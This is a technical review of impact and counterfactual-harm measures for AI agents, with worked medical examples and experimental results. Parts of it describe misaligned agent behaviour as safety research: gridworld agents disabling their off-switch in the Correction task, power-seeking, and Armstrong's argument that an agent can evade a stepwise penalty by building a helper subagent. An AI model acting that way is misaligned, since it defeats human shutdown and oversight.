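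Using the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random events, does not guarantee a correct replay. Suppose a program draws one random number u between 0 and 1 for each patient, and untreated patients die if u is below 0.5. If treated patients die when u is below 0.2, the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. If they instead die when u is above 0.8, everyone who dies after treatment would have lived without it. Both versions give survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it, but the expected harm is 0 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

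The simulator therefore has to represent the real causes, and both runs have to use each random number for the same event. If the treated run draws an extra number for the injection, every later draw shifts by one place and the runs no longer match. A computer game's program determines everything that happens in the game, so a careful programmer can meet both conditions. A patient simulator fitted to survival rates may not meet them.

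### Bounds on the harm

Without a causal model, we can still limit h, because no group in the first table can contain fewer than zero patients. This puts h between 0 and 20. As probabilities, the bounds for both treatments are

max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) = 0 and min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2.

The lower bound rises above zero only if treatment reduces the survival rate, because then at least one patient who died would have lived without treatment. The upper bound holds because a harmed patient must be among both the 50% who would survive without treatment and the 20% who would die with it.

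Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in the penalty when the causal model is unknown. This is safe in the sense that if an action scores at least as well as the default even with its harm overstated, its real benefit is at least 1 + λ times its real harm.

It is also very cautious. Each treatment now scores 0.8 − 0.2λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent treats nobody once λ exceeds 1.5. At λ = 2, 30 more patients in every hundred die than would under treatment 1, which harms no one. When λ is below 1.5, the agent has no reason to prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2, so it may choose treatment 2 and cause harm for no gain, which it would avoid if it knew the causal model.

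*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives bounds on the fraction of people whom a change hurts. In one example, an online experiment shows some users version A and others version B, and half of each group clicks. The change may affect nobody, or it may win over half the users and lose the other half. If each user's two responses are independent, it loses a quarter of them. More detailed data can narrow this range.

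To tighten the bounds, Kallus divides people into groups by their recorded characteristics, calculates both bounds within each group and averages the results. He proves that the same data cannot give tighter bounds. We can apply his formulas to the two treatments, supposing that the trial also recorded one of the three hidden factors.

| Factor recorded | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
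|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Resistance to treatment 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Allergy to treatment 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0.1 |

Recording whether each patient is robust is enough to solve both rows of the original puzzle, because robust patients always survive untreated and other patients never do. Treatment 2 lowers the survival rate of robust patients from 100% to 80%, so it must kill 20% of them, or 10% of all patients, since half are robust.

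Kallus proves that data determine the fraction of people harmed only when, for almost everyone, the recorded facts make the outcome certain under at least one of the two options. Facts such as age or a blood test result rarely do that. Even if a doctor gives each group whatever works best for it on average, the data are always consistent with her choices having hurt nobody, but they usually can't prove it.

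### What monotonicity adds

We can also get an exact answer by assuming monotonicity, which in the medical case means that treatment never kills a patient who would have survived without it. Then h and the expected harm are both 0, and the expected benefit is 0.3. This is correct for treatment 1 and wrong for treatment 2, though the overall survival rates are compatible with the assumption in both cases. A designer can't use monotonicity to find out whether a treatment kills anyone, because it already assumes that the treatment doesn't.

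Monotonicity is more useful when it concerns something other than the harm being measured. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies programs that require an expert to choose from a short list of possible answers. Such a program causes harm if the expert would have been right on her own but is wrong with the list.

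Some programs shorten the list of answers an expert chooses from. If shortening a list that still contains the right answer never turns a correct choice into a mistake, such a program causes harm exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. Researchers can then count these cases from the expert's unaided decisions, before anyone uses the program.

Suppose a doctor makes 100 diagnoses on her own and gets 80 right. The list would have omitted the right answer in 5 of those 80 cases and included it in 15 of the 20 she got wrong. The harm is then 5%.

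An experiment can't confirm the assumption, because it concerns what one expert would do with two different lists in the same case. Straitouri and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version, in which shortening the list never lowers the average success rate as long as the right answer remains on it. Experimenters can test this by giving lists of different lengths to different people.

The weaker version can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm, from 5% to 20% in our example, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of four. Among the cases where the list contains the right answer, the doctor makes 15 mistakes alone and at most 15 with the list. In the worst case, all 15 mistakes with the list are in cases she would have got right alone. Adding the 5 cases where the list omits the answer gives the upper limit of 20%.

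### Should unobservable outcomes guide decisions?

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl's approach to harm "dangerously misguided". They defend the standard rule of treating whenever treatment raises the recovery rate, arguing that no other rule using the same information leads to more recoveries.

Mueller and Pearl give an example that combines trial data with records of patients who chose their own treatment. The percentages below come from their figures.

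| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in the trial, treated | 49% | 49% |
| Recovery in the trial, untreated | 21% | 21% |
| Share who choose treatment when free to | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery among those who choose treatment | 70% | 27% |
| Recovery among those who decline it | 70% | 70% |
| Probability of benefit | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Probability of harm | 0.21 | 0 |

Seventy percent of men choose treatment and 70% of those recover, which is 49% of all men. The recovery rate of treated men in the trial is also 49%, so men who would have declined treatment never recover if they get it. By the same arithmetic, men who choose treatment would never recover without it. Treatment therefore saves 49% of men and prevents the recovery of 21%. Similar reasoning shows that treatment harms no women, although the trial results are the same for both sexes.

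Suppose a doctor treats only if the probability of benefit exceeds three times the probability of harm. For men, the probability of benefit is 0.49 and three times the probability of harm is 0.63, so she leaves them untreated. Dawid and Senn point out that 21% of the men then recover instead of 49%, and they find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

The example also suggests a better use for the extra data. If the doctor asked each man which option he wanted and followed his wish, 70% would recover. Dawid and Senn make the general point that it is better to observe such a characteristic in the individual patient than to use it to estimate harm in the population. Similarly, a test for the allergy in our example would show how much harm treatment 2 does, but it would also let the doctor stop giving it to allergic patients.

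They also object on philosophical grounds that a patient has a definite outcome under the treatment she did not receive only if the world is deterministic. Even then, doctors lack the information to predict that outcome. They conclude that a decision should depend on the probabilities we can estimate. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud agree and extend the argument to cases with several treatments and outcomes, where the standard rule is to maximise expected utility.

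Dawid and Senn are right that giving harm extra weight can lead to fewer recoveries, but a doctor can use harm to break ties without losing any expected recoveries. Their rule ranks the two treatments with an 80% survival rate equally, so this doctor would prefer treatment 1.

In their expanded 2026 paper, Beckers and colleagues observe that the standard rule is Mueller and Pearl's rule with zero weight on extra harm. They add that the participants discuss harm to single patients, although health policy usually concerns groups.

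Applying their own definition requires even more knowledge that can't be observed. The 16% harm they give for treatment 1 is correct only if the effects of the two treatments are independent. If everyone whom treatment 1 fails were allergic to treatment 2, the harm would be 0%, and if none of them were, it would be 20%. A trial of either treatment would not show how many of the people whom treatment 1 fails are allergic to treatment 2.

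The most recent dispute is about whether preferences over counterfactual outcomes are coherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine someone who must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, which kill with probability 1/6 and 1/7. A counterfactual utility gives full credit when the 1/6 gun spares a player whom the 1/7 gun would have killed, but half credit when the 1/7 gun spares a player whom the 1/6 gun would have killed. If the two outcomes are independent, the 1/6 gun scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the 1/7 gun scores ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 1/14, so the deadlier gun scores higher.

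Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a choice based on the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. A judge can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. Suppose 1/6 of people are rearrested after release and 1/7 after bail, with bail preventing rearrest for about 14% of people and causing it for about 12%. The judge might accept the slightly higher rearrest rate after release to avoid harming people through state coercion.

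They also prove that counterfactual utilities satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if preferences apply to the full set of outcomes a person would have under every option. The axioms can fail if we apply them only to outcomes that actually occur. This proof rebuts the objection that counterfactual utilities are incoherent, but it doesn't determine how much weight harm deserves and cannot supply the missing joint distribution.

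In the roulette example, the choice of gun depends on that distribution. Let k be the probability that the 1/7 gun kills someone whom the 1/6 gun would have spared. The rule selects the safer gun if k is below 1/42 and the deadlier one if k is above it. No number of games would reveal k, since each player faces only one gun.

Koch and colleagues describe which counterfactual utilities avoid the problem. A utility's average depends only on the separate distributions of each option's outcomes if and only if the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of one option. The harm penalty is not such a sum, because it applies only when the patient both died and would otherwise have lived.

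### Confounded records and wrong models

Hidden confounding can distort both families of measures. Suppose an agent learns from the patients in Mueller and Pearl's example who chose whether to take the treatment, without accounting for the link between their choices and their health. Among the men, 70% recovered whether or not they took it. With recovery as the auxiliary reward, the agent calculates an AUP penalty of 0 for men, whereas the penalty calculated from the trial data is 0.28.

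Among women in its data, recovery falls from 70% without treatment to 27% with it. These figures give an AUP penalty of 0.43 and bounds on expected harm of 0.43 to 0.70, but treatment actually harms no women. The bounds allow for every joint distribution consistent with the separate distributions of outcomes with and without treatment, but they can be wrong if those separate distributions are wrong. Kallus therefore assumes that the recorded characteristics account for any link between people's treatments and how they would respond.

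An agent that tries actions at random avoids this kind of confounding, as a randomised trial does. But random experiments would be dangerous in treating patients or driving cars, so an agent built for those tasks may have to learn largely from records of what other people did.

Combining records with a trial is also risky because the two groups have to be alike. If the recovery rate of treated men in the trial were 48% instead of 49%, the calculation would give men who decline treatment a −3% chance of recovering if treated. Dawid and Senn note that such impossible results are evidence that the assumptions are false, unless sampling error or bias explains them.

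Dawid and Senn doubt that the groups are ever similar enough. In TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis drugs, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical designs, yet their patients differed noticeably at the start, and those taking lumiracoxib had different results in each part. Dawid and Senn's own rule requires less from a trial, only that a treatment that helped on average in the trial also helps on average elsewhere.

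Errors in a causal model are harder to correct than errors in a model of separate outcomes. An agent that believes 90% of treated patients survive, when only 80% do, will keep making wrong predictions and can learn from them. But if it wrongly believes that treatment 2 harms nobody, it can remain confident in that belief no matter how many patients it treats.

### What an impact measure needs instead

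AUP and stepwise relative reachability do not need the joint distribution, but they need a way to predict what will be possible after acting and after doing nothing. An AUP agent can learn this from experience. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent estimates the value of every action for each auxiliary reward and updates all of these estimates after each step. With 30 auxiliary rewards, it learns 31 sets of values, one for each auxiliary reward and one for the penalised task. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, although learning takes longer as the discount factor approaches 1.

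An agent can compare single steps using only learned values. Inaction rollouts also require a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, because the agent has to simulate several steps that it never takes. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues gave perfect models to the agents that used rollouts. Relative reachability requires a reachability estimate for every ordered pair of states. A world with ten objects that can each be intact or broken has 1,024 states, and so over a million pairs.

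Both measures also need a no-op, an action that does nothing, and the agent has to know its consequences. An agent that has always treated its patients can't learn the no-op's value from its past experience. If it has to learn by trying, it must sometimes do nothing even when that is dangerous. Counterfactual harm has the same problem with its default action.

The remaining requirement is a representation of the state, and a more detailed one can replace part of a causal model. If the state includes whether the patient is allergic, treatment 2 lowers an allergic patient's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0. A version of AUP that counts only losses then gives a penalty of 0.5 for allergic patients and 0 for everyone else. Since 20% of patients are allergic, the average penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the counterfactual harm. The penalty for treatment 1 stays at 0.

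With survival as its only auxiliary reward, this version of AUP calculates Kallus's lower bound, the smallest harm consistent with the data. Richens and colleagues recommend the upper bound. When the state omits the allergy, AUP gives the same two treatments a penalty of 0, while the cautious harm measure gives them 0.2, and we cannot tell from the survival rates which is closer to the truth.

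## What happened when the measures were used

Most tests of impact measures have taken place in simulated worlds, where experimenters can count the damage an agent does. Harm researchers have worked largely with human decisions and synthetic patients, so they have had to estimate the harm, often with the same assumptions they used to prevent it.

### AUP in five gridworlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each of which invites a different fault:

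- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- In Damage, it can run into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it can stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. The experimenters also keep a score that the agent never sees, which equals its reward minus 2 if it commits the fault. Success without the fault therefore scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and success with the fault scores −1.

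Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. Most of the agents planned up to nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards and a penalty weight λ of 0.67.

| Agent | Worlds failed |
|---|---|
| AUP | None |
| AUP without a model | Correction |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP with inaction from the start | Offset |
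| AUP counting losses only | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

These results support the arguments about baselines and about counting gains, but they provide little evidence on whether attainable utility is a better measure than reachability, because the relative reachability agent used a baseline of inaction from the start and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains, but they did not test this. They also note that it passes Offset without discounting.

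In the Correction task, the agent cannot both accept shutdown and reach its goal, so the best outcome is to accept shutdown with the goal unreached, and an agent that never moved would pass. AUP's success there is informative only because the same agent, with the same λ, finished the other four tasks. Model-free AUP left its off-switch alone only when λ exceeded 1, and at those values it never reached the goal in any task.

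### SafeLife

Those gridworlds have a few dozen states each. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a far larger test, presented in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), to measure progress on avoiding side effects. They thought AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Some tasks reward it for building grey cells in marked places and others for removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward.

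Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on four of these tasks. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn the values of a reward that assigned each state a random number. They generated one auxiliary reward in a different way:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
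2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them, reduces each picture to a single number. This number is the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spends a million steps learning how much of this reward it can attain from each situation.
4. It then trains on the real task, with a penalty for changing what it can attain.

This procedure does not identify green cells as important. The experimenters measure side effects by comparing where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had left the board alone. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

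The main comparison is with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. The AUP agents used the same algorithm with the penalty added.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build, with more green cells on the board | 63% | Lower |
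| Build, with spawners that create yellow cells at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The last row shows the most impressive result, because simpler methods fail when the board changes by itself. Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. This agent caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where the boards were static, but earned less reward. With the spawners, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

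The 28% in the first row probably makes the method look better than it is. Turner and colleagues adjusted their settings on that task alone and then used them on every task. They also evaluated each agent on the boards it had trained on, usually eight. In separate runs on the same task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects. Side effects tended to increase with the number of boards, although AUP still did better than PPO when every episode used a new board.

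It is also unclear why the method works. Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary reward is enough because destroying a pattern reduces what the agent can attain under almost any reward. If so, more auxiliary rewards should do no harm, but agents with four or eight did surprisingly badly. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects. The penalty may also have helped the agent learn the task, since AUP learned faster than PPO once the penalty began. If so, some of the improvement did not come from preserving options.

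A cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels, reduced side effects by 48% compared with PPO in the spawner task but only slightly in the other three tasks. The autoencoder therefore seems to help, though using it takes about a third more computing time than PPO.

### Future tasks in gridworlds

Later in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus in another set of gridworlds. Sushi, the conveyor-belt restaurant, tests for interference. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path, and in Box, the agent can push the box either into a corner or aside. They added two worlds based on Sokoban, in which the agent collects two or three coins and may wedge the same number of boxes against walls on the way. The coins disappear when collected, so the agent cannot finish without doing something irreversible.

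The table gives the average number of faults per episode. In Sushi a fault is an interference, and elsewhere it is a side effect.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
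| Future tasks, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method's results match the theory's predictions. The reversibility bonus makes no difference in the last three worlds, and the baseline removes the interference without affecting anything else.

The exact method also runs out of memory with three boxes and three coins. The approximate version replaces the list of reachability values with a small neural network that estimates how reachable any goal is from any state. With two coins, an agent using this version causes about a quarter as many side effects as an agent without a bonus, and with three coins about a third as many. Krakovna and colleagues consider this promising for larger problems and plan to improve the approximation in future work. But the error grew when they added just one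 box and one coin, so the method may do worse in a setting as complex as a kitchen.

None of the five worlds tests for offsetting. In a deterministic world, the future-task bonus is equivalent to relative reachability with inaction from the start as the baseline, which failed Turner and colleagues' Offset test when it used discounting. A future-task agent would therefore probably put the vase back on the belt too.

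### Limiting the harm of a shortlist

For causal definitions of harm, Straitouri and colleagues reported a test with human participants in 2024. Their program gives a person a shortlist of labels for a picture, and the person must choose from it.

To measure the harm, Richens and colleagues would start from a user's answer with the program's list and ask how she would have answered alone, which requires deploying the program first. Straitouri and colleagues start from her unaided answer and ask how she would have answered with the list. Averaged over all cases, both approaches count the right answers lost because of the list, but the second can use data collected before anyone is at risk.

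A threshold between 0 and 1 controls the length of the list. At 0 the list contains only the label that an image classifier ranks highest, and at 1 it contains all 16 labels, so the person is effectively working alone. The designer sets a limit α on the average harm. The program looks for the shortest lists that keep the average harm within that limit on a calibration set, a sample of pictures with known labels and people's unaided answers. It counts one extra harmful case as a margin for error, so with 1,000 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, it can accept at most 9 harmful ones.

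The first dataset contains 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, who labelled photographs blurred by different amounts of noise. The second contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using shortlists. Straitouri and colleagues set α to 1% and 5%, calibrated on a tenth of the pictures, and repeated each experiment 50 times with different samples.

Harm usually stayed within the limit, and the chosen lists were often longer than necessary because the calibration sets were small. But every threshold below 1 caused some harm. With a limit of 1%, the threshold that gave the highest accuracy always caused more harm than the limit allowed.

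We can calculate that, on the noisiest pictures in the main results, a limit of zero would lower accuracy by at least 7.5 percentage points compared with the best threshold. Only the full list never turns a right answer into a wrong one, and it leaves people to choose as they would alone, when they were right 77.1% of the time. The best classifier was right 84.6% of the time. People given only its first choice would be equally accurate, so the best threshold achieves at least 84.6%.

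The main experiments assume the stronger form of monotonicity, which no experiment can confirm, so the reported harm depends partly on that assumption. Under the weaker form, the range of possible harm was often wide. The study also evaluates only a program with one adjustable number, so it does not show how an agent with many possible actions would behave under the same limit.

### A policy trained to avoid harm

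Richens and colleagues' drug-dose model involves a single choice of dose and no learning agent. Vaskov and colleagues applied counterfactual harm to reinforcement learning in 2024, and Li and colleagues trained a harm-averse policy for treating HIV in 2026.

Li and colleagues used records of 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. Each month, the policy chooses one of four drug combinations, one of which is the reference action. The training method first subtracts λ times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, then applies standard offline reinforcement learning to the adjusted records.

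Estimating the harm rate requires an assumption about how a patient's outcomes under two drug combinations are jointly distributed. The outcomes are treated as normally distributed with a correlation ρ, which cannot be estimated from the records. The choice of ρ can change the harm rate a great deal. Suppose one combination is better than the other by 1 point on average, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The better combination then harms 24% of patients if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5 and nobody if ρ is 1.

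With ρ at 0, Li and colleagues obtained these estimates:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Harm penalty, λ = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Harm penalty, λ = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Harm penalty, λ = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |

Li and colleagues describe the outcomes with and without the penalty as comparable. At λ = 5, the harm rate falls by 70%, but the outcome also falls by 16%, a loss many doctors would consider substantial. Still, all three penalised policies do far better on both measures than the treatment in the records.

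Going by the averages, the policy trained with a penalty of λ = 3 oddly does worse on its own objective than the policy trained without one. The penalised policy scores 5.324 − 3 × 0.122 = 4.96, while the unpenalised policy scores 6.063 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26. The averages leave out discounting, and estimating a policy's results from other people's treatment decisions is imprecise, so the training may have worked better than it appears. At λ = 7, the penalised policy scores higher, at 4.64 compared with 4.19.

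The harm figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Li and colleagues repeat the analysis with ρ at 0.5 and 1 but list the same harm rate of 0.268 for the unpenalised policy each time, even though their formula depends on ρ. They also do not report the outcome of always giving the reference combination, which by definition harms nobody. If that outcome were close to 5, the learned policy would add very little.

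The policy also compares outcomes one month at a time, so it misses delayed damage, just as the harm-averse Bellman equation does.

### What happens as the weight rises

In both families, an agent that takes the reference action incurs no penalty, so a large λ can make it take only that action. In SafeLife, AUP worked with a final λ of 0.1. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

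An agent can also settle on inaction because of how it learns. If the penalty is heavy from the start, the agent may stop acting before it has learned how to do the task, and so never find a better policy even if one exists. Turner and colleagues therefore raised the penalty weight λ gradually, from 0.001 to 0.1.

The two families differ in when this collapse occurs. AUP penalises the agent for finishing its task, whether or not that hurts anyone, which is why the gridworld agents had a ceiling at λ = 1. A harm penalty doesn't apply to harmless success, so a harm-averse doctor stops treating patients only if every useful treatment might harm somebody. That situation is common in practice, though, and using the upper bound on harm makes it more common.

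How bad a collapse is depends on the reference action. A SafeLife agent that stands still only wastes electricity, and an expert who loses her shortlist performs as well as she did before she had it. An HIV patient would get the reference drugs every month, but a patient whose doctor falls back on no treatment may die.

A weight that works in one experiment cannot be used to choose the weight in another, because the formulas differ. The gridworld λ of 0.67 multiplies a penalty that has been divided by a scale, the SafeLife formula has no scale, and Li and colleagues multiply a probability. Krakovna and colleagues give a rule for choosing the weight of the future-task bonus. They try eight values and keep the largest that still lets the agent earn the full task reward, or 90% of it in the approximate version. The rule does not require a list of side effects, but it does require trial runs,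 and the runs with agents that are not cautious enough would be harmful in a hospital, though they are harmless in a gridworld.

### A fixed limit on harm

A designer who finds λ hard to interpret can instead limit the probability of harm. A limit of 5% means the same thing in every study, while the meaning of a given λ varies. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a method for learning whom to treat while keeping the chance of making the next patient worse off than she would have been untreated at or below a chosen limit, α.

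A limit on harm also leads to different choices than a harm penalty. If only treatment 2 is available, a doctor with a harm penalty treats everyone or no one, depending on whether the penalty's weight λ is below or above 3. Treating everyone would cause a harm of 10%, so a doctor with a limit of 5% can treat half of her patients, chosen at random, and 65% of all her patients then survive. Li and colleagues show that for any weight, some limit leads to the same policy. Finding a weight to match a given limit is less useful here, because the only weight that permits treating half the patients is 3, and at that weight the doctor is indifferent between treating any share of them.

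How many patients she can treat depends on what she knows about the harm:

| What the doctor knows | Largest possible harm if she treats everyone | Share she can treat | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 5% | 51.5% |
| The survival rates | 20% | 25% | 57.5% |
| The causal model | 10% | 50% | 65% |

The first row is the trivial solution that *Conformal Policy Learning* warns about. Treating 5% of patients at random always meets a 5% limit, even if the treatment harms everyone who gets it. A guarantee that a policy meets its limit is therefore worth little without evidence that the policy also helps people. To do better, a policy has to identify patients whom the treatment would harm and avoid treating them.

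Unlike a penalty, a limit gives an agent no reason to reduce harm further once it is below the limit, so the agent may use up the whole allowance for a tiny improvement in the average outcome. A designer could combine the two, using a limit to rule out unacceptable policies and a small penalty to choose among the rest.

### The missing comparison

These experiments do not show which family works better, because the tasks and scores have almost nothing in common:

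| Experiment | Reference point | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| AUP gridworlds | Doing nothing at each step | One chosen fault per world |
| SafeLife | Doing nothing at each step | Displaced green cells |
| Future tasks | Doing nothing from the start | Faults per episode |
| Shortlists | The expert working alone | Right answers lost |
| HIV treatment | One drug combination | Estimated share of patients made worse off |

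The results cannot be compared on a common scale, because the impact experiments measure effects such as displaced green cells and the harm experiments measure effects such as a patient being made worse off. The impact experiments reward an agent for leaving things alone, so they would count a successful medical operation as a fault. The harm experiments do not count damage to something nobody values yet.

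A fair test would place both kinds of agent in the same simulated world, with the same task, learning algorithm and reference policy. The world would contain simulated people, whose welfare the program records, and objects that matter to nobody. The experimenters could rerun each episode with the same random events but with the reference policy in control. Comparing people's welfare in the two runs would give the true counterfactual harm, if the simulator represents the real causes. The experimenters could also measure what the agent and the people could still do after each episode, and report every score for every agent.

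SafeLife would be a reasonable starting point because it can generate new boards automatically and already calculates what would have happened without the agent. It would need inhabitants who depend on some of the patterns. The test should also include cases on which the measures give different results: a cold night that the robot can end at any time, a useful irreversible operation, access rights that nobody has misused yet, two treatments with the same survival rate, and a road on which doing nothing causes a crash.

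The information each agent receives matters as much as the choice of cases. A harm-averse agent that is given the correct causal model and everyone's utilities should cause less harm almost by definition. A more useful comparison would give every agent the same limited experience and give the harm-averse agent wrong or incomplete utilities. If it still causes less harm than AUP when, say, a tenth of the utilities are missing, its extra requirements are worth meeting. Otherwise, a measure that doesn't have those requirements may be safer.

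Experimenters should also vary λ for each agent and compare agents that earn the same task reward, for instance 90% of what an unpenalised agent earns. Otherwise, an agent that does less will look safer for that reason alone. For the same reason, the comparison should include an agent that always takes the reference action and one with both penalties. To avoid the problem with SafeLife's best result, experimenters would have to choose their settings on some boards and report results from others.

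## Capable agents in open-ended settings

An office agent built on a language model might work for days with a company's email, calendar, files and payment system. People would read its messages, change their plans in response and send it new requests. The experiments on impact measures used grid worlds, and the experiments on harm gave the program only a few options. Each of the five parts of a penalty is harder to specify in an office.

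### A week of office work

Suppose the agent has copied half of a customer database to a new server and is choosing its next step. "Doing nothing" could mean that it sends no more commands, that the copying job it started also stops, or that a colleague notices it has stopped and finishes the work. The designer has to pick one of these as the baseline. In inaction rollouts, the agent stays silent, whereas real colleagues would probably restart it within the hour. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent has to predict how the company would have managed for a week without it, including whom the company would have hired.

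The number of states makes reachability hard to compare. A one-kilobyte text file has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible contents, too many to list, let alone weight sensibly. Office software also keeps logs. If the agent cannot edit the log, reading a file and deleting it both add a permanent line, which makes every state without that line unreachable. Exact relative reachability would therefore penalize the two actions similarly. The designer can exclude the log from the measure, but she has to make such a decision for every kind of trace the agent leaves, and some traces matter, such as a false entry in a medical record.

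Effects also spread beyond what the measures can capture. In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, Turner gives the example of vases on the other side of the planet, which would never show up in AUP's calculations. With the discount factor of 0.996 from his gridworlds, a reward 5,000 steps away is weighted at about two billionths of its value. Causal definitions of harm don't discount distant effects, but they need a causal model that includes them.

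Many of the people a capable agent affects are strangers to it. An email to a mailing list reaches people whom the agent knows only as addresses, and a harm measure needs a utility for each of them. An average reader's utility would not be enough, because a message that helps most readers might reveal where one of them lives.

Small risks add up over steps and across copies of an agent. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of hurting someone and the agent takes 1,000 steps a day, the chance that it hurts someone is 63% on the first day and over 99% by the fifth. To keep the total risk over those five days below 1%, the designer would have to limit the risk per step to about one in 500,000. With 1,000 copies running, the limit would be about one in 500 million per step, which no test could verify directly.

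Copies also make it harder to say which agent caused a harm. Suppose 100 copies of an agent, working for different patients, each send one request to a clinic's booking site, which crashes at 60 requests. If any one copy had done nothing, the other 99 requests would still have crashed the site, so each copy's impact and counterfactual harm are zero. Holding other facts fixed doesn't help, because the other requests are among those facts. Under the definition of actual cause, any 41 copies together caused the crash, but no single copy did. A company could treat all its copies as one agent whose default is to send nothing. This would be much harder if the copies belonged to a hundred different companies.

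### Limiting power and limiting damage

In his comments, Turner distinguishes two purposes of impact measures. One is to stop a very capable agent from seizing power, and the other is to prevent unwanted side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He concentrates on power because he thinks preventing side effects is hopeless if a superhuman agent is free to seek power. In his 2022 thesis, he presents AUP as something to use while nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests.

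He expects that a clean solution to power-seeking, if there is one, would not require describing what things in the world mean to people. Preventing all side effects would require this, because some effects are bad only under particular values and others are too distant to reduce the agent's options. Armstrong made a similar point about the car at the red light, where a pedestrian dying and a pigeon flying off the road are both changes, but only the death is bad.

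Vika replied that the deviation measure can distinguish killing the pedestrian from startling the pigeon, since the killing removes more options. She agreed that impact measures will probably need some knowledge of what matters, but thought agents could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world. Koen Holtman, another commenter, doubted that anyone could match people's views on the lives of humans, cats and pigeons by tuning constants in a formula about lost options. He also argued that seeking power becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two parties with different goals meet, so a useful model has to include more than one party.

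Holtman's point seems right for an office agent. Its access to a payment system is dangerous because other people own the money, and a measure of the agent's own options does not represent that ownership. Turner answered that the simplest workable design would only need to keep the agent's own power low. Whether AUP can do even that is a separate dispute.

### Power held by another agent

AUP measures what the agent itself could attain. Stuart Armstrong objects in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that this may not count power held by a second agent. Similarly, a company limited to owning ten trucks can get round the limit by contracting a haulier that has a hundred.

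The stepwise baseline is the easiest to defeat. Its penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, because the action then matches the baseline. If the agent builds a second agent and then stops acting for good, it incurs no further penalty, whatever the second agent does. Only the building can incur a penalty, and Armstrong shows in a small gridworld that the first agent can build the second without ever changing its own attainable values.

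Suppose an agent incurs a penalty of 0.1 at each of 50 steps if it does a job directly, but only a single penalty of 0.1 if it builds a helper to do the job. Weighted by λ, the totals are 5λ and 0.1λ. The agent therefore has an incentive to build the helper even though doing so is still penalized, and this incentive grows with λ.

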